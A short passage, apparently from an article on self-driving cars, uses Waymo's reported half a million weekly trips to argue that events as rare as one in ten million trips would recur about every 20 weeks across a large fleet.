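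Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that it provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a condition that affects one trip in ten million would occur about every 20 weeks. If the heavy-tail argument is right, there are many kinds of events that rare, and a large fleet will keep encountering them.
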